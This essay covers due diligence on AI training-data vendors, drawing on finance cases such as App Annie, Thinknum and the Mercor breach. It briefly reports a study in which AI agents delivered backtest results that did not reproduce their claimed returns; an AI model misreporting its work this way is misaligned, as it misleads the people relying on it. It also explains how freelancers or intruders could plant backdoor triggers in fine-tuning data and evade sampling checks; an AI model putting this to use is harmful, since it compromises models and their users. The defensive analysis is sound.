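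Berg, Fabisik and Sautner found something similar in Refinitiv's scores. In *Is History Repeating Itself?*, higher scores were linked to better share performance in the rewritten data but not in the original data. Liang (2021) notes in *Discussion of “Rewriting History II”* that the study compared downloads from September 2018 and September 2020, and that 87% of the observations had lower scores in the later download. Refinitiv often did not announce the changes. Wealth Professional's *Should investors watch out for ESG data revisionism?* reports that a spokesperson rejected the study's claims.

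Backfill bias comes from history that a vendor adds after the event. If a vendor began selling its data in 2021 but the records go back to 2015, someone may have put together the first six years later and chosen companies that had turned out to be interesting. FISD's form includes the year when the vendor first offered the data, so the fund can compare a strategy's results before and after that year. If the strategy works only on the earlier records, the fund should distrust them. Leaving out failed companies also inflates backtest results. *Survivorship Bias in Emerging Market Small-Cap Indices* (2026) finds that backtests on today's members of an Indian small-company index overstate performance by about 23%. A Sharpe ratio of 1.2 on such data might be only 0.95 on complete data.

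The researchers also look for changes in the panel, the group of people or devices whose behaviour the vendor records. Suppose a card-spending panel has a million cards, each with $50 of monthly spending at the grocery chain. The vendor then signs up a new bank and adds 200,000 cards with $80 each. Total recorded spending rises by 32% and average spending per card by 10%, although nobody has changed their habits. To correct for this, the researchers can follow only the cards that were in the panel throughout.

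Finally, the fund compares the data with an independent source. For data on a grocery chain, that source could be the sales the company later reports, official retail statistics or another vendor's feed. Two vendors whose feeds agree may have bought their records from the same supplier, so the upstream contracts also help the fund check that the feeds are independent.

Recomputing a vendor's impressive results is better than trusting its report. *FINCosmos* (Cao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) had AI agents find data on the web, run backtests and deliver the results to a simulated investor. In 120 sessions, no agent delivered a list of trades that reproduced its reported returns. The investor approved 23% of the sessions, but all of them failed an automatic check.

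### After the contract

Many funds used to stop checking a data vendor once they had signed a contract and started using the data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the app-data vendor App Annie with fraud for misleading its customers. About seven months later, in April 2022, SEC examiners published a risk alert describing failings they had seen at investment firms. US law requires these firms to keep and enforce written procedures against the misuse of material non-public information, and the examiners judged the firms' vetting of data vendors by that standard.

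Akin Gump's *SEC Division of Examinations (Finally) Speaks on Alternative Data* (2022) quotes the SEC examiners' findings. Some firms had checked vendors in an "ad hoc and inconsistent" way, or checked only some of them. Others had no procedure for dealing with warning signs about a source, or couldn't produce documents showing they had followed their own rules. Some had vetted vendors at the start but had no system for deciding when to vet them again, either after a period of time or after a vendor changed how it collected data. Debevoise's *The SEC’s New Risk Alert Warns about the Use of Alternative Data* (2022) advises firms to give staff criteria for recognising warning signs and a clear route for reporting them.

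Repeat reviews matter because a completed questionnaire goes out of date. A vendor that collected all its data from its own app in January may be buying half of it from a broker by June, and its January answers wouldn't show the change. Lowenstein Sandler tells vendors that funds dislike contracts that renew automatically without a chance to review them at least once a year, and that funds want prompt notice of any problem with the data. FISD's *Thought Leadership & Publications* describes a vendor scorecard with more than 70 attributes, which customers can fill in as often as they like.

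A yearly review is probably too slow for training data because a vendor can replace most of its freelancers between deliveries. A lab should ask what has changed each time a new batch arrives and repeat the full review if the change is important.

### Eight questions for a training-data vendor

A laboratory can use FISD's questions about contracts and consents with little change, but it must also check that the contracts permit model training. The questions in the table below cover who made the data and who could have altered it. The middle column gives the nearest equivalent in finance.

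| Question for the vendor | Nearest finance equivalent | Evidence that would support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote and reviewed each item, and did they work for you or another firm? | Who provides the underlying information? | A log of writers, reviewers and dates. The laboratory picks 50 items, and the vendor traces each to a real person. |
| How do you know that writers are who they claim to be? | Identity and credential checks on experts | Check records for writers whom the laboratory picks, and the rejection rate with reasons. |
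| How many items can one person supply across all their accounts? | Limits on repeat calls with one expert | Item counts by writer and payment account, and a demonstration of the software that enforces the limit. |
| Who can change an item after the writer submits it? | None | A list of people with access, a full edit history, and file fingerprints from submission and delivery. |
| Which AI models wrote or edited the text, and from what material? | The generative AI appendix | Model versions, saved prompts, and the source of any text in the prompts. |
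| Could any items come from a benchmark? | How do you deal with look-ahead bias? | A search for overlap with public benchmarks, which the laboratory repeats with its private ones. |
| In the past five years, has anyone broken into your systems or your suppliers', or have you removed a writer for dishonesty? | Breaches and removals at expert networks | Incident reports that list the affected deliveries, and anonymised accounts of removals. |
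| What has changed since the last delivery? | The SEC examiners' finding on changed collection methods | A dated list of new suppliers, tools and instructions to writers, and a contractual duty to report changes. |

The laboratory should choose which records to see, because a vendor given the choice will send its tidiest. It should also be suspicious of some reassuring answers. For example, a vendor that has never rejected an applicant probably doesn't check applicants carefully.

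A log of who wrote each pair also helps a reviewer choose more useful samples. Suppose the cooking lot had 100 writers and the vendor's reviewer read five pairs from each, instead of 400 at random. If the dishonest freelancer had submitted only the planted pairs, all five of that freelancer's pairs would contain "on a copper Tuesday". If the freelancer had hidden the 200 planted pairs among 1,800 honest ones, the chance of seeing at least one would drop to about 41%.

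Limiting each writer to fewer than ten pairs would require about 4,400 writers for a lot of 40,000 pairs. A looser limit is still worthwhile because it reduces the damage one person can do, but it can't meet the fine-tuning tolerance without other checks.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

Funds' questions are mostly about the law. WilmerHale's *Alternative Data in ESG* (2022) notes that some firms have avoided datasets that predicted figures such as quarterly revenue so well that they might count as inside information. A poisoned dataset can pass this kind of vetting without anyone lying. The cooking vendor may have proper contracts with all its freelancers, the right to sell their work and no history of lawsuits. It would truthfully say that it knows of no problem, because the freelancer hasn't told it.

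A fund also gets regular feedback on the data it buys. If it uses card data to estimate sales at 50 retailers that report quarterly, it can compare its estimates with 200 sales figures a year. A laboratory gets no such feedback about a backdoor until someone uses the trigger.

Some of the funds' rules would make a laboratory less safe. A fund leaves the latest three months out of a trial to avoid inside information, but an attacker who joined the vendor last month would have put their poison in that part. A sample of fewer than 100 rows is enough to show what the fields look like, but it would probably miss poisoned data. If ten of the 40,000 cooking pairs were poisoned, 100 random pairs would have only about a 2.5% chance of including one, and the vendor may not choose the sample at random.

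The trial is a better test of quality than of security. A laboratory can follow Zhang and colleagues by training two small models that differ only in whether they were trained on the lot, then comparing their scores. But it can't expect the comparison to reveal a trigger that nobody thought to test for.

Keeping old copies of the data is the most useful habit against tampering. Researchers discovered the rewritten analyst recommendations by comparing downloads from different years, without the vendor's help. A laboratory that stores every delivery can likewise compare an updated dataset with earlier versions and ask the vendor to explain each change. This finds alterations made after the first delivery, but not poisoned data that was there from the start.

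Checks on writers' identities also carry over to training data. The typical expert who lies to a network presumably wants the fee, but a saboteur might be a real chemist with a degree and excellent references, and would pass. The checks still make it harder for one person to pose as ten freelancers at five vendors, which matters to any laboratory that sets a separate poison limit for each source.

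## Vendor failures in finance and AI

A freelancer with real credentials can pass an identity check and still plant poisoned data. Questionnaires can also fail when a vendor's chief executive is willing to lie, and the app-data vendor App Annie passed them for more than three years. The SEC later published unusually detailed findings, so readers can work out which checks would have caught the problem.

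### App Annie's altered estimates

App Annie had a free product, Connect, and a paid one, Intelligence. Companies with mobile apps gave Connect their app-store logins and got charts of their downloads, revenue and usage. Intelligence, which brought in nearly all of App Annie's money, sold subscribers estimates of these figures. According to the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of App Annie Inc. and Bertrand Schmitt* (2021), more than 100 trading firms subscribed, and they paid more than other customers.

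App Annie promised app companies that it would pool and anonymise their figures before a statistical model used them. It told trading firms that the model used only this pooled data, that the app companies had consented, and that public companies' data stayed out of the model. This exclusion mattered because a public company's download figures can be material non-public information. It also claimed to have internal controls and to review its compliance regularly, and repeated this in answers to funds' due diligence questionnaires.

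These assurances were false for most of the period from late 2014 to mid-2018. Bertrand Schmitt, the co-founder and chief executive, had agreed to keep some public companies' data out of the model, but nobody wrote the policy down until April 2017. The written version was much narrower than the sales pitch. It excluded only revenue data, and only from companies that earned more than 5% of their revenue through apps. All the download and usage data still went into the model, and App Annie didn't make sure staff followed even this policy.

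App Annie also changed the estimates by hand after the model produced them. Its Delivery Team, a group of engineers in Beijing, looked up the real figures in Connect and moved the estimates closer to them. The engineers focused on the apps that most interested the highest-paying customers and on estimates that customers had complained about. They kept no record of their changes.

In 2017 the team added an automatic step called error-halving. If an estimate was too far from the real figure, the software cut the difference in half. For example, if the limit was 20%, an app had 1 million downloads and the model estimated 1.4 million, customers would receive an estimate of 1.2 million. App Annie advertised that 80% to 90% of its estimates for top-ranked apps were within 20% of the actual figures, and the adjusted estimate would just meet that standard. The Chief Data Scientist refused to help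 build error-halving because he thought better estimates should come from a better model. The engineers built it without the data scientists and phased it in over several months so that customers wouldn't notice.

Customers complained about inaccurate estimates, but the SEC describes no customer who discovered the alterations. App Annie stopped the alterations in June 2018, after it learned that the SEC was investigating. The SEC (2021) says that examinations by its staff, including members of its private funds unit, contributed to the case. App Annie paid $10 million and Schmitt paid $300,000 to settle, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the SEC's first enforcement action against an alternative-data provider.

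### Why the questionnaires failed, and what an audit could have found

The questionnaires failed because App Annie lied, but an honest employee could have given the same answers, because Schmitt and the Delivery Team hid the alterations from other executives and the sales staff. Some employees knew that a "QA" (quality assurance) step existed, but not what it involved. FISD's form, which came later, requires two people at the vendor to review the answers, but at App Annie the second reviewer would probably have known no more than the first.

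A trial wouldn't have helped either, because a fund that compared App Annie's altered estimates with companies' published results would have found them impressively close. App Annie improved its estimates by looking up the correct figures, which resembles benchmark contamination. A training-data vendor could do the same by having its editors find the answers to a public benchmark and rewrite a batch of data to match.

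An auditor with access to the production process would have had a much better chance of finding altered estimates. The auditor could have picked 50 delivered estimates, rerun the model on the original inputs, and compared the results with what customers received. The SEC gives no figure for the share of estimates that were altered, but if it was 5%, a random sample of 50 would include at least one about 92% of the time. Choosing apps that customers had complained about would improve the odds. The auditor could then have asked who made each change and why, and App Annie would have had no records to show.

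Running the model again wouldn't reveal the public companies' data, because the same data would go in both times. The auditor would also need a list of the model's inputs. A laboratory can ask for both kinds of evidence. For the cooking lot, it would compare 50 pairs as their writers submitted them with the same pairs as delivered, and find out what the writers worked from.

Two easier requests might also have worked. A fund that asked for the written policy before April 2017 would have learned that none existed, and one that read it afterwards could have noticed how little it covered. A fund could also have asked to speak to the Chief Data Scientist instead of the sales team, although he might not have told an outsider about the dispute.

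### The recommendations database that changed

App Annie changed its figures before delivery, so a customer who had kept every file would have found nothing wrong. Stored copies are useful when a vendor changes the data after delivery, as happened with I/B/E/S, the database of analysts' share recommendations studied in *Rewriting History*. A researcher who buys such a database expects it to show what analysts recommended on each past date.

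Ljungqvist and colleagues found between 6,580 and 97,582 changed records, depending on which downloads they compared. According to the paper's abstract, the choice of download affected results including the profitability of trading signals.

WatersTechnology's *Academics to Revise Report on 'Missing' Thomson Data* reports that the first draft compared snapshots of the database from 2002 and 2004 and criticised omissions. The researchers had to withdraw that draft when Thomson Financial, which then owned the database, gave them new information. The published version still found widespread changes. Comparing two downloads can prove that records changed, but the buyer usually needs the vendor to explain why, so it makes sense to ask before accusing anyone.

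Comparing stored deliveries is more useful to a laboratory when there are fewer legitimate changes between them. Suppose the cooking vendor sends an updated lot in which someone has poisoned ten existing pairs. If the update changes 1.6% of the 40,000 pairs, the lowest rate in the recommendations study, a reviewer can read all 640 changed pairs. If it changes 21.7%, the highest rate, there are 8,680 to read, and a random sample of 400 would have only about a 38% chance of including a poisoned pair. A laboratory should therefore ask vendors to change only the pairs that need correcting.

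### Thinknum runs short of money

A fund that subscribes to a data feed relies on the vendor to stay in business. Thinknum, which sold data scraped from the web, was one of the best-known alternative-data vendors in May 2022. On 10 May, Neudata, a firm that tracks the industry, reported that Thinknum staff had missed paychecks and a co-founder was on leave. The Daily Beast, citing several people familiar with the matter, identified the co-founder as Justin Zhen. WatersTechnology's *SEC warned that alt data is rife with due diligence risks* described an office with a skeleton crew. The trouble emerged days after the SEC warned in April about how investment firms vet data vendors.

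These reports are about pay and management, and are not evidence that Thinknum's data was wrong. But a vendor that can't pay its staff may keep delivering data after it has stopped checking it. Its employees may also leave with their passwords still working, or become easier to bribe. A vendor's financial trouble is therefore a security concern for a laboratory as well as a risk to supply.

A buyer needs a vendor's recent accounts, an estimate of how many months its money will last, and the number of people who collect and check the data. Questions about consent and inside information wouldn't reveal that the vendor is running out of cash. The buyer can also verify some simple claims by phone. When The Daily Beast called the number listed for the press team, it reached Zhen's own mobile phone. A woman listed as a co-founder on the masthead of Thinknum's news site told the reporter that she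 had resigned in March and had never been a co-founder.

Like Thinknum, Thasos was an alternative-data company that struggled. Business Insider described its problems when it was about to name a new chief executive. A portfolio manager told the outlet that there might be "a bit of an alternative data bubble". If so, buyers should expect some vendors to fail for ordinary commercial reasons, and should repeat the financial check each year.

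### The Mercor break-in

Mercor recruits engineers, lawyers, doctors and other specialists to produce training data for AI laboratories. In early 2026 its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They relied on Mercor to protect their project instructions, which could show rivals how the laboratories train their models.

The break-in started at other organisations. LiteLLM is a free software library that lets a program use many AI models through one interface. On 24 March 2026, hackers uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the public site from which Python programmers download packages. These versions searched a computer for passwords, cloud keys and database logins, and sent them to the hackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM's developers used when preparing releases and that the hackers had already compromised.

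The malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes. TechInformed puts LiteLLM's downloads at nearly 95 million a month, or about 88,000 in an average 40 minutes, though not everyone would have received the newest version. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report the problem to PyPI.

Removing the package didn't cancel the stolen logins. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded data. Hartman's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026) notes that the intruder reportedly got in with a stolen login for Mercor's private network. On 31 March, Mercor became the first victim of the campaign to publicly confirm a breach.

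According to LiteLLM, users who had "pinned" an older version of its package were safe. Pinning means specifying the exact version to install instead of accepting the newest. A laboratory can ask a vendor for the file that lists its pinned versions, which is better evidence than a promise that the vendor scans its software for malware. LiteLLM's developers scanned their software, and they believe the hackers got in through the scanner.

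### What Mercor confirmed and what the hackers claimed

Mercor (2026) published its findings on 25 June, after investigating with outside specialists, including Google's security firm Mandiant. It concluded that the breach had exposed sensitive details of "only a very limited subset" of its almost five million experts. It said the effect on customer information was also very limited, because many customers run projects on their own platforms. It found no effect on employee data.

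Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that the extortion gang Lapsus$ said it had up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. A different group, TeamPCP, had planted the malicious code in LiteLLM, and it was unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. According to Hartman, Lapsus$ claimed to have 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and about three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The gang published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. These samples make it plausible that the gang had some real data, but they don't establish how much.

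The number of people affected is also uncertain. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that the breach put more than 40,000 people at risk. That is less than 1% of five million, so Mercor's "very limited subset" could be a group of similar size. Nolan also mentions reports that the hackers had obtained customers' datasets and details of secret projects, but calls them unconfirmed. In its later statement, Mercor acknowledged some effect on customer information but did not say what kind.

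Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects but said it was investigating. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor as Breach Sends a Chill* lists OpenAI and Anthropic as reviewing whether the breach had exposed their training data. The Next Web noted in April that Anthropic had made no public comment.

Meta later ended its relationship with Mercor after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. Mercor claimed in its June statement that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it in recent months. That is hard to reconcile with Meta's departure, unless Mercor doesn't count Meta as a frontier lab.

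The breach doesn't seem to have done lasting damage to Mercor's business. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reported in July that the company was in talks to raise money at twice its October 2025 valuation, though the deal might not close. Laboratories shouldn't assume that fear of losing customers is enough to make a vendor invest in security.

### Whether anyone altered Mercor's data

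Neither Mercor nor the press coverage of the breach reports any altered training data. However, Mercor's public findings don't mention a search for alterations, and its list of security improvements doesn't include a check of data it had already produced. Mercor gave each customer separate findings, so the laboratories may know more.

The theft still raises a question about integrity because a stolen login may let someone edit files as well as copy them. TechInformed notes that Mercor's projects can use Slack, Airtable and Notion. Airtable and Notion are shared workspaces where anyone with the right permissions can change text. An intruder with access for up to seven days would have had plenty of time to edit ten fine-tuning examples, which is about as many as a laboratory can safely tolerate.

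It is more likely that nobody tampered with the data. Lapsus$ makes its money from extortion and stolen data and has no obvious reason to plant a backdoor. Customers who ran projects on their own platforms were also less exposed, unless the stolen logins worked there too. But thieves sometimes pass stolen logins to other people. Hartman describes the distribution of stolen credentials to about 300,000 users of a criminal forum. Nobody has publicly linked that distribution to Mercor's training data, but a laboratory can't rule out tampering just because the known hackers wanted money.

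The stolen information could also help with a later attack. The Next Web reports that the breach may have exposed laboratories' criteria for selecting data and their instructions for labelling it. Someone who knew these criteria could write poisoned examples that meet them. If Lapsus$ really has the interviews and identity documents, a criminal could use them to pose as a qualified expert at another vendor.

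To investigate, a customer could have asked Mercor for the edit history of every item that existed during those seven days, preferably from a log the intruder couldn't change. It could then have compared the items with copies or file fingerprints saved before 24 March. For items with neither, it could have shown a sample to the original writers and asked whether the words were theirs.

Mercor sent its detailed notices to experts 87 days after the intruder's last day of access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in Europe 28 days after the latest collection date for its training data. A laboratory that waits for a vendor's final report may train and release a model on the suspect data before the report arrives, so it should set the data aside as soon as it learns of a break-in.

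### When monitoring creates new risks

Checking for fraudulent contractors can create sensitive data. A vendor may film interviews, collect passports and record workers' screens to check that the right person is doing the work. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary, reports at least seven class actions against Mercor and lists biometric data and computer screenshots among the exposed material. Teiss reports that plaintiffs also allege Mercor monitored contractors, shared information about them with clients and used interview recordings to train AI without adequate disclosure. Mercor denies the allegations.

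Laboratories still need vendors to check identities, but vendors don't have to keep every recording forever. They could keep the result, date and reviewer's name for each check, and delete the video once they no longer need it for disputes or legal reasons. Laboratories could then audit the process by watching some new checks take place.

Similar problems can occur inside a laboratory, with no outside supplier to blame. In April 2026 Meta began collecting detailed data on its employees' computer activity to improve its AI systems. TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026) reports that Meta paused the programme in June because people across the company could see the data. People who can see data can't necessarily change it, but a laboratory should know who can do either, and test this by trying to open and edit the files from an ordinary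 employee's account.

Customers could have noticed some of the warning signs in this table at the time, while others would have appeared only in an audit.

| Failure | Warning sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| App Annie altered estimates after the model had run | Estimates improve after a complaint, but the vendor can't explain what changed in the model | Run the model again for 50 delivered estimates and ask for a record of every difference |
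| App Annie used public companies' data despite its promises | No written policy until April 2017, then one much narrower than the sales pitch | Read the policy and compare it with a list of the model's inputs |
| Records in the recommendations database changed between downloads | The same past date has different entries in two downloads | Store every delivery, compare versions automatically and ask for a reason for each change |
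| Thinknum missed paychecks | Few staff, a press number that reaches a founder's mobile, and a listed co-founder who denies the title | Review accounts and staffing each year, and call the people the vendor names |
| A malicious software package exposed Mercor's systems | The vendor installs the newest version of outside software automatically | Inspect the list of pinned versions and test how quickly the vendor can cancel stolen logins |
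| An intruder could have edited Mercor's training data (no reported case) | A break-in at a vendor whose project files are editable online | Set recent deliveries aside, then compare them with earlier copies and edit logs |
| Meta's employee data became visible across the company | Ordinary accounts can open restricted training files | Try to open and edit the files from an ordinary account |

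## Checking the legal right to the data

App Annie broke its promises to the companies that supplied its figures. To avoid buying data with a similar history, a laboratory traces the data back through each owner to the people who made it. Nobody in that chain can pass on more permission than they received, so the laboratory needs to see every agreement and confirm that each one covers training a commercial model.

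### Licensed collections

Suppose a vendor offers a laboratory 300,000 recipes from the archives of 60 magazines. The vendor's contract with the laboratory proves only that the vendor promised it had the rights. Each magazine's contract with the vendor is better evidence, and it should allow both resale and model training. The magazine's own rights depend on its contracts with its writers and photographers, and this is often where permission is missing. A contract from 1998 may cover printing a recipe, and perhaps putting it on a website, but not selling it to an AI company.

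Ownership can be hard to establish even when the owner would be paid for proving it. A recent settlement with Anthropic pays the owners of several hundred thousand books about $3,000 per book. The official website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, describes a procedure for claimants who disagree about how to divide the payment, with a neutral expert deciding the cases they can't resolve themselves.

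A random sample of recipes is a weak test because one bad contract affects every recipe supplied under it. If one magazine never agreed to model training and supplied 1% of the recipes, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including any of that magazine's recipes. The laboratory should read all 60 contracts instead. It can then pick a few recipes from each magazine, check that the contract covers their dates, and ask some of the writers whether they sold the magazine the right to license their work.

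The laboratory can also look for sources that the vendor didn't mention. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that data producers should embed canary tokens, unique strings that show up if someone copies the material. If a lot contains a canary from a publisher that isn't on the vendor's list, the vendor should explain how it got the material.

### Scraped pages

There is no signed contract when a crawler copies a page, so the laboratory needs a record of the copying. The record should contain the page's address, the date, any licence on the page, the site's terms of use and its robots.txt file. The laboratory also needs a legal argument for using the page without permission. In the United States this is usually fair use, a defence that allows some unlicensed copying. The EU's exception for text and data mining lets people copy works they can lawfully access unless the owner has reserved the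 right.

Robots.txt is a request that a crawler can ignore. The file can set different rules for different crawlers, so a site may disallow OpenAI's crawler but allow Common Crawl's, and OpenAI could then get the same pages from Common Crawl. The file also comes from the site's owner, who may not own the text. For example, a blog that has copied 500 recipes from a cookbook can have a robots.txt file that allows every crawler.

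Terms of use that forbid scraping may support a lawsuit, but it isn't clear how strongly. X sued two nonprofits that had scraped tweets to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeal judges seemed sceptical of X's claims in October 2026, and that one questioned the claim for contract damages. This offers a laboratory little reassurance, since judges may be more lenient with researchers than with a company that sells what it builds. The law on public code licences is also unsettled. In September the same court upheld the dismissal of a suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over code on GitHub, but Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* explains that the programmers who sued hadn't properly raised their theory about AI inputs.

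Scraped data often can't be traced to its source because somebody lost or never kept the web addresses. Techdirt's *California’s AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) criticises a bill that would make developers identify the copyrighted works they trained on, and argues that the information to do so often doesn't exist. That may be true of many web pages, but developers sometimes seem to know less than they should. Meta, when sued for copyright infringement, listed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. The judge called this "rather fanciful", according to Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful*.

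To test a crawl, a laboratory could draw 200 pages at random and check each site's robots.txt and terms as they stood on the day of copying, since the current versions may differ. If all 200 pages pass, the laboratory can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1.5% of the crawl's pages have a problem. In a crawl the size of Common Crawl's for August 2026, 1.5% is still 32 million pages.

### Data that contractors write

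Under US copyright law, a freelancer generally owns what they write until they sign the rights over. The laboratory therefore needs both the writer's signed assignment to the vendor and the vendor's assignment or licence to the laboratory. If the vendor hired a second firm to find writers, the laboratory needs that firm's contracts too.

A writer can also sign over rights they don't own. OpenAI's vendors pay professionals to imitate real office work, and a lawyer who needs a realistic contract may adapt one from a former client. The client still owns that text and may have a right to keep it secret. The laboratory can choose 50 items, match each to a signed assignment of rights, and search the web for long identical passages. This would catch a recipe copied from a blog but not a confidential contract, because the original isn't online, so the laboratory also needs to ask some of the writers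 what they worked from.

### Text that a model generates

Using synthetic data requires permission under the licence or terms of service of the model that generated it, as well as the right to use the material in the prompts. The two models that generated the K2 Team's mathematics solutions are both under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and does not restrict what people do with the output. However, the public code in the team's programming prompts has its own licences.

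Providers of commercial models commonly forbid customers to use the output to build a competing model. A frontier laboratory builds competing models, so a vendor that used such a service to generate a batch of data may have had no right to sell it to the laboratory. The laboratory can ask for the saved prompts behind 50 items, trace the source text in them, and check whether the vendor's bills match the model it says it used. It can also search the batch for passages that name the model that generated them, which vendors often forget to remove.

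### What licence audits found

A licence label on a download page is a poor substitute for checking the legal right to the data. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers and lawyers, traced more than 1,800 public text datasets back to their creators. The sites that hosted the datasets omitted the licence more than 70% of the time, and more than half of the licences they gave were wrong. The errors often made a licence look more permissive than the datasets' creators intended. By checking the original papers and repositories, the group cut the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30%, so much of the missing information was available at the source.

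The group's later audits found restrictions in the sources from which datasets were built. In 2024 it examined almost 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the content in widely used datasets came from sources that restricted commercial use. A buyer who read only the dataset's licence would have missed those restrictions. The group also studied 14,000 websites behind three popular web collections. Within about a year, sites had used robots.txt to restrict crawling of at least 5% of the text in C4, one of these collections, and at least 28% of the text from its most important sources. Terms of use restricted 45% of C4.

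These figures are old and describe free public datasets rather than private ones with a vendor to question, but they are still a good reason to distrust licence labels. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying licences cryptographically to a manifest, a list of a dataset's files with a fingerprint of each. This would stop anyone from swapping the licence later, but it would not correct a licence that was wrong at the start.

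### Bartz v. Anthropic

A laboratory may be allowed to train on a book and still face legal claims over how it obtained its copy. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. They accused it of downloading more than seven million books from pirate libraries, according to *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026).

In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled separately on how Anthropic had acquired and used the books. He found that training a model on them was fair use, and he accepted Anthropic's practice of buying and scanning printed books. But he held that Anthropic had wrongly acquired millions of books from pirate websites, and that later using some of them lawfully didn't excuse this. Anthropic could have bought a cookbook for $25 and scanned it without legal difficulty, but a pirated copy could cost the company about $3,000.

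Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A new judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, after Alsup retired. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that authors or publishers had claimed about 91% of the more than 482,000 books covered. The first payments went out in the week of 23 November, at $2,203.56 a book, or roughly 70% of each award. The rest depends on Anthropic's last payment of $450 million. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reported on 20 November that the company's stock market listing had made that payment due within 30 days. Two law firms are still appealing their exclusion from the lawyers' fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*.

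Because the case settled, no higher court reviewed Alsup's reasoning. A different judge also found Meta's training on authors' books to be fair use, but Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say* reports that 13 authors asked in June 2026 for permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings on the question. A laboratory can't be certain that training will stay lawful, but it can keep a receipt for every copy at little cost, which would have saved Anthropic a great deal of money.

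### Orders to delete models

Anthropic had to destroy its pirated files, but it kept its models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has gone further in cases about personal data. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms that came from it.

The FTC's 2021 order against Everalbum applied the same remedy to machine learning. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users it would delete their photos if they deactivated their accounts, but it kept them. It also used faces from users' photos to develop facial recognition. The FTC made it delete the photos and any model it had developed "in whole or in part" with the users' facial data. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms built on data its app had collected from children without their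 parents' permission. The FTC's 2023 order against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its shops, required the company to delete the images and the algorithms built on them, and to tell third parties to do the same.

Those systems are small compared with a frontier model, and the cases rested on consumer protection and children's privacy law, so they are weak evidence of what would happen to a laboratory that had only infringed copyright. The wording "in whole or in part" should still worry a laboratory, because applied literally it could require deleting a model trained on trillions of tokens because of one bad lot. The danger is greatest with personal data that people didn't properly agree to share, as the disputed claims about Mercor's interview recordings allege. If a laboratory must use a lot whose consents are doubtful, it could train an adapter on that lot and leave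 the main model alone, since an adapter takes little work to replace.

### What developers must disclose

Two laws now require developers to publish information about their training data. In the EU, providers of general-purpose models must fill in the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). California's AB 2013 lists 12 items that developers must disclose, which AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces in full.

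| | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2 August 2025 for new models, 2 August 2027 for older ones | 1 January 2026, for systems released since the start of 2022 |
| Licensed data | Whether the developer has any, and whether it is text, images or something else | Sources or owners, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data |
| Scraped data | Crawler names and behaviour (including respect for robots.txt), dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Sources or owners, and collection dates |
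| Contractors' data | A description in prose | The same general items |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it | Whether the developer used any |
| Updates | Every six months if the developer trains the model further, or sooner after a major change | Before each substantial modification, including fine-tuning |
| Enforcement | Since 2 August 2026, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Probably through the state's Unfair Competition Law |

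The EU template is least informative about the data a developer buys. A developer with a hundred licensing deals only has to tick a box and give the type of content, because the Commission assumes that the rightsholders already know what they signed. The template also counts a Common Crawl snapshot as a public dataset, so a developer that uses one instead of crawling the web itself doesn't have to list any domains. The regulator checks that developers have filled in the form correctly, but doesn't check individual works.

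Large developers were slow to comply. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched in January 2026 and found no summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They found four from smaller developers, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. Microsoft answered the question of whether it had used public data by writing that it follows the laws on personal information. The document got an F for usefulness. By the time enforcement began in August, the AI Accountability Lab could assess 39 summaries, with 20 still missing.

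A good grade mostly means that the developer filled in the form well. Bria AI, which trains only on licensed data, got an A for usefulness, although the template required it to disclose very little. The section on synthetic data may be the most useful part for a buyer. It names the model that generated the data and links to that model's own summary, if one exists, so the buyer can trace the data back one step.

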